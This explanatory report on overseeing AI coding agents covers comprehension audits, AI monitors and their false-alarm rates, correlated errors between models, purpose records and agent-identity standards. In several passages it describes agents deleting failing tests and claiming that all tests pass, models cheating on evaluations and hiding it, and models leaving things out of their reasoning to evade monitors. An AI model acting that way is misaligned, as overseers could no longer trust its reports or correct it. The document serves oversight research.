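Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. Its team explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, and the team lead answers that the program leaves it out of the ranking. But a colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. The routine measures had all looked healthy, with every change reviewed and every test passing.

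In a second invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd result and handled it badly, but can describe the possible causes and admits what is unknown. The engineer's team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests understanding and leaves errors of judgement to others.

### How many audits are enough

An organisation can't audit everything, so it has to work from a sample. Let f be the true failure rate, the share of contributions whose teams would fail an audit. One randomly chosen audit passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a chance d of finding at least one failure, that last figure must be no more than 1 − d. Solving for n gives

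n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. With a failure rate of 25 per cent and a wanted chance of 99 per cent, the formula gives 16.01, so it takes 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest this as a modest budget for three months.

| True failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
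| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 17 audits all pass, a failure rate as high as 25 per cent is very unlikely, but with a rate of 10 per cent, all 17 would still pass about one time in six. The formula also assumes that auditors never miss a failure. If they recognise only 70 per cent of failures, the visible failure rate falls from 25 to 17.5 per cent and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 24. Failures probably cluster within teams, so auditing one team several times provides less information than spreading the same number of audits across the organisation.

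The formula works for any random check, including the firm's four daily spot checks of changes that look harmless. If one in ten of those changes is really risky, the engineers need 22 checks, or about five and a half working days, for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Auditing the engineers themselves would take less time. If they can explain only the 30 per cent of changes they have read, they will fail 70 per cent of audits, and four audits have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The engineers might reply that they understand the product well enough without having read each change. An auditor could test that too, for example by asking how the billing code now handles a refund.

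### What the audits would cost and where they could fail

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits at a leading laboratory, with two auditors working full-time for about three months. They estimate 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A large laboratory could easily manage this, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. At a firm with two engineers, one audit would take more than a working week of one person's time, so the firm would need a lighter check, such as having one engineer explain a randomly chosen change to the other without help from AI.

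The larger weakness is that nobody has tried a comprehension audit. The grading rules are untested, and two auditors might grade the same meeting differently, so the proposed trial would measure how often they agree. It couldn't settle whether the audits work. If auditors found few gaps, the staff might understand their work or the questions might have been too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues say the trial couldn't show which.

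Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. Few organisations have the expertise to examine a leading laboratory, and those that do mostly depend on its voluntary cooperation, so an auditor who fails a team just before a major release may not be invited back. Competing laboratories would also be tempted to weaken the standard. The proposal's remedies are an independent review board and, eventually, a law requiring laboratories to use accredited auditors they don't choose.

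A more basic objection is that stopping work until people understand it gives up much of what automation offers. A laboratory that pauses alone also loses ground, perhaps to a less careful rival. Bodkin and colleagues reply that human approval means little when the person approving doesn't understand the system, and that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. The strength of that reply depends on how well AI reviewers work.

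## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A monitor is an automated checker, often itself a language model, that reads agents' activity and flags problems. Agent D at the five-agent firm already does part of this job, since it checks each change before releasing it. A monitor could also read everything behind the 40 changes, including the searches, test results and abandoned attempts, which the two engineers will never have time for. Developers typically have one leading model review what another does, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

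### What a monitor reads and what it does with it

Suppose agent C can't get a test of the refund code to pass, so it deletes the test and hands the change to agent D. The monitor can look for evidence of this in C's actions, its messages, or its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out what to do. C's actions include deleting the test, but programmers also delete tests for good reasons. In its message, C may tell D that all tests pass, which is now true. The reasoning may contain a line about the refund test being in the way, which would show why C deleted it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that monitors now commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

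An agent's own account of its work deserves the least trust. AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated in some of the tests, for example by looking up answers online. In less than half of cases, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong when asked about it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

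The monitor receives the trace of a run and a description of what counts as a problem. It returns a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, and usually a short explanation. If the score exceeds a threshold, ordinary software can block the next action, stop the run or pass the case to a person. Many systems work in layers because reading everything carefully costs more. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes Watcher, a product from the research organisation Apollo Research that checks a coding agent's actions before they happen. A fast general filter looks at everything and sends suspicious activity to a more specialised checker, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it.

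The person who investigates an alarm starts from the monitor's explanation, which can be wrong even when the alarm is right. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested this on three collections of small programs. GPT-4o correctly described a bug's symptom, such as a wrong output, 95 to 100 per cent of the time, but named the right type of bug only 58 to 71 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones probably do better. Still, an engineer given the wrong bug type could spend half an hour looking for missing code when the fault is a wrong value.

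### Why most alarms are false

The firm releases 40 changes on each of 250 working days, or 10,000 a year. Suppose that 10 of these are dangerous, perhaps because they expose customer data, and that the monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous changes and 1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 dangerous changes and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 109 alarms (8 per cent) are for dangerous changes, even though the monitor classifies 99 per cent of all changes correctly.

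Let p be the share of changes that are dangerous, t the share of dangerous changes that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, f matters much more than t. Catching all 10 dangerous changes would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8 to 9 per cent, but halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 15 per cent.

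Moving the threshold trades missed problems against false alarms. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the firm over a year at each setting.

| Threshold | Dangerous changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at 30 minutes per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 500 | 2% | 255 hours |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 55 hours |
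| High | 6 of 10 | 10 | 38% | 8 hours |

The middle threshold is worth using even though it raises eleven false alarms for every real one. Engineers would need 5,000 hours to read all 10,000 changes, but only 55 hours to read the flagged ones, which include nine of the ten dangerous changes. They still have to recognise a dangerous change when they see it, and after many false alarms they may start to dismiss alarms unread, as people do with permission prompts.

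The same rates would be unworkable at a large laboratory. Anthropic has 50 million or more transcripts a week, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce at least half a million false alarms a week. Anthropic's own system flags far fewer transcripts, and AI reviewers settle about 99.95 per cent of the flagged cases, so a problem they wrongly dismiss will probably never reach a person.

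### Why developers rely on monitors anyway

Only other AI systems can read fast enough to do the checking. On 30 November AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about AI that helps to build AI. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that an average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, AISI expects companies to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could carry over into later models.

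Monitoring is also fairly cheap, because a monitor can read each trace once, while the agent rereads its history at every step. A 30-step run like the earlier example contains about 30,000 tokens of new text, which would cost 12 cents to read at $4 per million tokens. The firm could therefore monitor all 40 of agent C's runs for less than $5 a day. Sub-agents and longer runs would raise the cost, but an engineer's time would still be far more expensive.

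Investigating an incident afterwards also requires AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, was one of three auditors who examined an incident this year involving about 12,000 agents. According to Inc. Russia, Greenblatt said the volume of data made it impossible to work out what had happened without AI.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over code inspection from people. One objection it considers is that unsure human reviewers usually say so, while a model may silently approve the change. The paper proposes requiring several different models to agree before a change goes through, and training reviewer models to answer "I don't know". Neither remedy helps if all the models are confidently wrong in the same way.

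The laboratories already monitor their own coding agents like this. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarises an analysis of their public disclosures by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. As of June, OpenAI used a leading reasoning model to monitor about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Anthropic used several layers of monitoring, and people there read about 30 summaries a week. Both companies reviewed sessions only after they had ended, so a risk score could arrive after the code had been added to the codebase. At the firm, 30 minutes could be long enough for D to release a change and E to write to 15 customers. By August, Anthropic also had a monitor that could block actions as they happened.

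Companies can more easily report how much their monitors cover than how well they work. The share of decisions that Anthropic's monitor blocked doesn't show how many it should have blocked. METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring when they reviewed it in July and August. OpenAI says it has patched them in its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR also judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

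The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also describe how monitoring can get worse without anyone changing it. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps comparing it with the old one's behaviour until someone updates the rules. Over months, reviewers also start to judge what looks normal by the agents' own code and tests. If the agents consistently miss a kind of error, the tests meant to catch it can miss it too.

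### Shared mistakes

A second model is useful as a checker only if it catches errors the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second set, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

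Suppose agent D checks agent C by answering the same questions and approving C's answer whenever the two match. If C gets 100 questions wrong and D gets 50 of those wrong too, random wrong answers would match on about 17, and D would approve those. If the two agents instead give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the 50, D approves 30. D still catches 70 of the 100 errors, so the check is worth having, but it misses nearly twice as many as it would if the models erred independently.

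Using a monitor from a different company may not help much. After controlling for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and about 7 in the second. The rest of the agreement also occurred between models from different companies. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may be worse at checking one another than their accuracy suggests.

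Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. The judges gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They gave too little credit to stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A firm that uses a small model to monitor a large one to save money should probably expect extra false alarms on the large model's best work.

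These were multiple-choice tests of models from 2025 or earlier, and models can choose the same wrong option because it is attractive, a reason that doesn't apply to code. But newer results on legal questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

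When only one model is right, a majority vote discards its answer. A monitor can instead send any disagreement to a person. This would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, since a lone dissenter is often wrong.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measures how much a repeated check adds in code review. It reports an overlap of 52.2 per cent between reviews by the same model, meaning that 52.2 per cent of all the findings in either review appear in both. If each review reports 10 problems, about 7 of those in the second review repeat the first and 3 are new. A second review by the same model therefore does find something, although the overlap doesn't show how many of the extra findings are real defects.

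### Monitors need reasoning they can read

In the deleted-test example, C's reasoning was the best evidence of why it acted. A monitor can use such evidence only if the model has to write out its thinking and the text reflects what it is doing. AISI tests new models before release, and Taylor and colleagues report that several of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

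*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are rough estimates of difficulty and don't translate directly to software. But if C can fix a simple bug without written reasoning, a monitor will have only its actions and messages to check.

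Newer models are also better at leaving specified things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI made a similar measurement, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, in which Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI gave the models it tested explicit instructions and has no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use. In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at avoiding detection by monitors.

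These changes make a drop in warnings harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra behaved better if the monitor caught the same share of problems in both models, but if it caught a smaller share of Astra's, some of the improvement is only apparent. The number of warnings alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

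Developers could also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If they penalise the model in training for what it writes there, it may learn to keep taking a shortcut without mentioning it, which is easier than giving the shortcut up.

A firm that never trains a model could have a similar problem. If its engineers keep rewriting agent C's instructions until the monitor stops flagging its reasoning, the agent might take fewer shortcuts, or it might only mention fewer of them. The engineers would have to look at the code to find out which.

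Monitoring AI systems' reasoning is useful for now. AISI considers it especially useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's safety report that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. In the incident that Greenblatt helped to investigate, the agents left traces of deception in their notes.

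The main alternative is to look inside the model. Companies such as Goodfire train small classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, which are harder to fake than outward behaviour. OpenAI is investigating this too. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The firm also couldn't use this method if it rented its models from a provider that doesn't share the activations.

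### Checking the checker

In its study of cheating, AISI tested its own monitor carefully. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts of cheating as a lower bound. The estimate of misses may also be too low, because the cases people had found were probably easier to spot than the rest.

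Random samples don't have that bias, but they often miss rare problems. Suppose the engineers draw their four daily spot checks, or 1,000 a year, from the changes that the monitor passed. With the middle threshold, the monitor passes 9,891 changes, one of them dangerous, so the engineers have about a 10 per cent chance of drawing it.

Human checks do better against a general blind spot. If the monitor always misses a kind of fault that affects 1 per cent of changes, engineers need 230 checks, or 58 working days, for a 90 per cent chance of drawing an example, by the formula from the comprehension audits. They also have to recognise the fault. If they notice only 39 per cent of such faults, the rate at which participants fixed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, they need 590 checks, or about seven months, for the same chance of noticing one. A small human sample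 can therefore show that a monitor is broadly unreliable, but not that it catches the rare cases that matter most.

Defects found in other ways provide further evidence. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for retrospectives, in which an organisation looks back at known defects and works out how much human and automated review each one received. The firm could do this with every customer complaint. If the monitor had given low scores to most of the changes behind the complaints, the engineers would know to lower the threshold or replace the monitor. However, this would reveal only faults that customers notice, and only after those faults had affected them.

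AI reviewers that can edit code need a stricter test than a count of plausible comments, which would miss errors the reviewers introduce. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) proposes asking whether the final program is more correct than the original draft, and counts the errors the reviewer fixed separately from those it introduced.

The best protection against shared mistakes is to check work against a reference that no model wrote. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews studies in which AI-written tests reproduced the errors of the model that wrote the code, and in which agents accepted faulty work from earlier agents with the same training. It concludes that without a fixed standard, AI review is unreliable, both missing real faults and rejecting sound work. It also acknowledges that none of these studies directly tested the simplest arrangement, in which one model writes,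 another reviews and neither has an outside reference.

At the firm, the payment provider's records could serve as such a reference. If agent C's change to the billing code makes the invoices differ from the payments, subtracting one from the other will reveal the difference, even if C, D and the monitor all found the code convincing. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison similarly prefers detailed logs of network activity to AI monitors, because a model that suspects another model is watching might try to deceive the monitor.

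Checks like these cover only what someone thought to record or specify. The payment records can confirm that an invoice is right, and the network logs can show which servers an agent contacted, but neither contains the customer's reason for asking for the change.

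## What would have to be recorded to show what the tokens were used for?

Suppose a customer of the five-agent firm complains in June that the program prints the wrong date on invoices, and an engineer traces the fault to a code change from 10 March. An auditor would ask who wanted the change and why, what permission allowed it, which agents made it, who used the result and what it cost. Nobody at the firm could answer from memory, because agent C has made about 2,500 changes since then.

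### Why the bill, the log and the account name aren't enough

The model provider's bill helps only with the question about cost, and not very well. If each agent has its own billing key, the firm can see that agent C's usage cost about $22 on 10 March. That is an average of 56 cents for each of 40 changes, but costs vary so much between runs that the average is a poor guide to the cost of any single change.

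An ordinary log lists events and their times. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a payment system that logs "payment executed" without linking it to the request, the approval or the agents in between. The firm's logs have the same gap. Agent C's log begins with the task that agent B wrote. B's log begins with 600 summaries and ends with 40 tasks. Unless B recorded which summaries went into which task, the auditor has to guess from the wording.

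The account name in the log often doesn't identify anyone either. Many firms run all their automated jobs under a single service account. If the five agents share one called "automation", the log has the same name beside the edit, the release and the reply to the customer. Reid and colleagues describe two related gaps. An agent may work for several people without recording whose request it is handling, or the firm may not link an agent's identity to the person responsible for it. They think existing technical standards can close all three gaps. Lending the agents an engineer's account is no better, because the log may then name the engineer for a release that an agent made while the engineer was asleep.

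### A purpose record for one change

A purpose record is a stored statement, attached to a piece of automated work, of who wanted it, why, within what limits and until when. The change from 10 March began with the crash that 15 customers had reported on the old version of the software. Call the engineer who accepted the task Helen Marsh. Its purpose record, with links to the agents, the result and the cost, might look like this:

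| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | 15 customers: ticket 48213 and 14 others | Ticket system |
| Why | "It shuts down when I export an invoice" | Ticket 48213, word for word |
| Who answers for it | Helen Marsh, accepted 10 March, 09:10 | Issue tracker |
| Limits | Old version only, no changes to billing code | Agent B proposes, Marsh confirms |
| Permission | Edit the export code and run tests | Access system |
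| Agents | B, run 1; C, run 17, with two sub-agents; D, run 17 | Software that starts the agents |
| Who used the result | Customers on release 4.8.2; E's replies to the 15 customers | Release and email systems |
| Cost | $0.56 for C's run, including sub-agents | Provider's billing data, split by run |
| Expires | 24 March | Standard limit of 14 days |

The auditor can now trace the change back to the task, the task to Marsh, and from there to 15 tickets and a customer's own words. If the customer who complained in June uses the new version, the auditor can also see from the limits field that the change reached people it was not meant to affect.

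The source of each entry, shown in the last column, matters as much as the entry itself. A language model writes only one of the nine entries, and a person confirms it. If agent B also filled in the reason, the record could preserve an invented one, such as the data-loss bug that no ticket mentioned, and make it look official.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a fuller version called decision–action lineage. It follows a piece of work from the source data to its effects, with a minimum set of fields at each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents. They also insist on separating a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In this case B recommended the fix, Marsh decided on it, and C and D carried it out, and a single "owner" field would not distinguish those roles.

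The authority to act ends on the expiry date, but the record stays on file. If C reopens the task in April, the tracker should block it until Marsh renews the authority. By then the customers may have moved to the new version, and nobody may need the fix. Fourteen days is a guess at how long a bug report stays relevant, and a firm would probably want a shorter limit for anything that involves payments.

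### Identity for every run, and permission that narrows

The name "Agent C" is too vague for an auditor, because there were 40 separate runs of agent C on 10 March. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance its own identifier, so that otherwise identical agents can be told apart. If every ticket, change and customer reply has its own run, and each run of C starts two sub-agents, the firm needs 1,361 identifiers a day, so software would have to issue them.

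An identifier is useful only if nobody else can use it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that proves the agent holds it. They advise against fixed API keys, which work for anyone who has a copy, don't identify the holder and tend to be long-lived. They would also keep the credential out of the language model's reach, so that malicious text can't trick the model into revealing it, and have the software around the model use it on the agent's behalf.

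Whenever an agent starts another agent, it should pass on only permissions it has itself, and usually far fewer than it has. Agent C may edit the export code and run tests, but the sub-agent it sends to search the code may only read it.

The narrowing rule runs into trouble between agents B and C. B can file tasks but can't edit code, so it can't give C permission to edit code either. If C edits the code simply because B asked, B has in effect bypassed its own limits. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to it because they tend to trust instructions from upstream. The firm's whole chain has this structure. C's authority therefore has to come from Marsh, through her acceptance in the tracker. Without that step, anyone who can influence 15 tickets could also influence the code.

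Permission can also go out of date halfway through a task. Suppose C starts work at 10:30, Marsh withdraws the task at 11:00 because she learns that the old version is about to be retired, and D releases the change at noon. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again before every privileged action, especially after a handoff or a delay. At noon, ordinary software would look up the purpose record, find that Marsh had withdrawn it and block the release. This check is a database lookup that needs no human attention, so it doesn't add to approval fatigue.

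### What the standards cover so far

A firm could build all of this for itself, but common standards become necessary when the tools come from different companies or an outside auditor has to read the records. Much of the drafting happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards of the internet. Anyone can post a draft there, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

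Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, which they revised in September 2026, would have the user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. It has four types of record:

- **Interaction records** cover what passes between people and agents, such as prompts, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** cover what an agent did to another system, as seen at the point where the action took effect.
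- **Delegation records** cover who gave authority to whom, for what and until when.
- **Authorisation transition records** cover each change in permission, including approvals, withdrawals and expiry.

The design assumes that the agent can't be trusted to report on itself, so a separate service stores the records, and the agent's record can be checked against the outside system's own. Two further safeguards are optional. Attestation is signed evidence of what software was running when it produced the record. A transparency log is a public or shared list whose entries can't be changed once added, so nobody can later deny that a record existed.

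An auditor could compare the draft's sample records to find an action taken before it was approved. In one record, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, from the same chain of work, the user approves a change at 10:02 from permission to read the calendar to permission to read and write. Neither record would look wrong alone, but together they show that the agent acted two minutes before it had approval. The samples only illustrate the format, and the order is probably an accident.

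OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many firms use to collect data about running software, is agreeing on common names for what happens inside AI systems, so that one tool can read another's logs. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, lists names for model operations, token use, agent steps, tool calls and content. Greptime (2026) lists recent additions, including the tokens a model uses for reasoning and a way to record the start of a workflow. A firm could use these names for the agents and cost fields in Marsh's record, but Wang's list does not include a customer's reason.

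| Work | What it would standardise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture | Linked records of requests, actions and permissions | Individual draft that no IETF group has adopted |
| Kasselman and colleagues' draft on agent identity | Identifiers, short-lived credentials, delegated permission | Adopted by an IETF working group, still a draft |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents | Names for steps, tool calls and tokens in logs | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 |

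Supporters of the audit proposal asked the IETF for a session to form a working group, which would have drawn up common record formats and ways to pass identifiers between systems. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Another individual draft, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), ties records to a declared intent and defines a package of evidence for regulators. That version expired in November.

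The identity work is further along. The working group on identity for software took over Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which mostly explains how to combine existing standards. One of these, OAuth, already lets people grant an app limited access to their accounts on millions of websites. API Evangelist, a site that tracks these standards, notes that the group has not yet published a standard, although its main document has been revised eight times since April 2024. It also finds that very few API providers can issue a credential tied to the person who delegated the work instead of to a general integration account. The firm can therefore record that Marsh authorised a change, but an outside service that C calls will often receive only the firm's identity.

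### When the records don't reveal the cause

Good records let an auditor follow the work, but finding what went wrong can still be difficult. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways the search fails. Records may be missing, the records may be complete but the decisive step hard to find, or the harm may come from many reasonable actions with no decisive step.

Missing records are the simplest problem to fix, and they usually result from design choices that looked harmless. If agent A overwrites its summary when a customer adds a comment, the earlier version that agent B read no longer exists. The firm needs to save the exact input each agent received, along with the model version and instructions it was using.

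When the records are complete, researchers have tried to automate the search by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which agent and which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately made the system fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the main test for this, called Who&When. Their best results were 53.5 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent in identifying the step. The test has only 184 logs, which human experts labelled by discussing each case until they agreed, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026).

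Who&When Pro, a successor, has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know the cause for certain. Models do much better on some of these runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is already "nearly saturated", and tests on 1,750 runs with several agents.

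However, some of the high scores may come from shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined three benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, and found that simple predictors could match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing one step with another. On Who&When Pro, clues such as a step's position or wording could reveal the planted error. Models newer than GPT-4.1 can use the same clues. A method that does well by recognising planted errors may do much worse on real ones, so the newer scores are hard to compare with the 2025 figures.

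A step's position in a run can by itself be a very strong clue to whether it caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always blaming the last step was right in 88 per cent of one model's failed airline runs and 96 per cent of its failed retail runs. Of the 34 failed airline runs, 14 had only one step to blame. A tool that scored 85 per cent on those airline runs would probably sound impressive, but it would do worse than a rule that ignores the log's contents.

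The rule would be useless for agent C. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs by restarting the agent from different points and measuring how often it still succeeded. The median decisive step came 28 per cent of the way through the run, and it never came at the end. In one 41-step run, the agent had an even chance of success at the start. That chance fell sharply at step 13, when the agent made its first edit, but the first visible sign of failure came at step 19. In 7 of the 47 runs, the agent made edits and failed with no visible sign, usually by submitting a fix that didn't work. An engineer who starts from the error message is therefore likely to start after the decisive step.

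Restarting is better evidence than asking a model to read the log, because it tests what would have happened. But the 41-step example needed 232 restarts, which would cost about $130 at 56 cents each, though a restart from halfway should cost less than a full run. The firm could spend less by testing only its handoffs. For example, it could correct the task that B wrote, run C ten times from there, and see whether the fault disappears. Ten runs at each of the four handoffs would cost about $22 at the same price. The firm could do this only if it had saved what each agent received.

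Some failures have several causes, and a test that accepts only one answer will mark a sensible reply as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore allows several failure-inducing steps in one run. Other harms have no faulty step. In the firm's out-of-office loop, for example, every reply and every summary is correct. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm belongs to all the participating agents together. They advise deciding which people answer for which part of the system before any investigation looks for a culprit. In the purpose record, Marsh answers for the change, whether or not anyone can identify the step that spoiled it.

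### When the chain leaves the firm

In the cases so far, one firm has owned every agent. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three levels, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. It can demand any record, withdraw any permission and switch anything off. If records are missing, the organisation didn't keep them.

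Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared agreement, for example as sellers on one marketplace, but each can see and stop only its own agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside a single firm, someone could cancel the order, but here the seller has already committed itself, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

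The agreement can extend the records across the boundary. Each organisation signs the part of the log that covers its own agents, and a shared identity system connects the parts. A signature commits the signer to that account of events, but it doesn't prove that they happened. The agreement can also require a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final, which would have given the manager time to object.

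Open environments have no common authority. An agent that meets others on the public internet can't be sure who runs them or whether several belong to the same person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Reid and colleagues point out that websites once had a similar problem proving their identity. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates automatically, largely solved it, but no comparable issuer exists for agents. Withdrawing an identity is also hard, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on it. Designers work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

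A firm can reach this last level without connecting its agents to anything new. The five-agent firm accepts tickets from the public, and some customers will have their own AI assistants write them. The record for a change may then end at ticket 48213, because the firm can't tell whether a person asked for the fix or an assistant decided to report a problem that its owner had never noticed. The accurate entry under "who wanted it" would be "unverified". The firm could ask the account holder to confirm such tickets before acting on them, at least when the change is expensive or risky.

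### Legal duties and the question of liability

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes logging and oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can identify risks and follow how the system operates. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would be long enough for the June complaint about a March change, but not for one that arrived in October.

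The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A log can meet the record-keeping duty without recording why the work was done. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, and those logs must identify the people who verified the results.

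None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. A chain that fixes bugs in ordinary business software would probably not count as high-risk even then.

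In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly. To address the shared-account problem, Reid and colleagues draw on the framework to recommend that firms give agents their own place in the system that manages staff access, with their own permissions.

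Neither the Act's logging rules nor the Singapore framework determines who is liable when a chain causes harm. If a single organisation runs the chain, that organisation is fairly clearly liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The five-agent firm can likewise expect to be held responsible for what agent E tells customers.

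It is much less clear when several organisations are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a traveller whose agent asks a booking agency's agent for a cheap flight, which then deals with the airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could have caused this, and without linked records the traveller can't tell which company owes a refund. Even with linked records, a court would have to decide how much care each company owed, and whether the airline's agent should have questioned an odd order.

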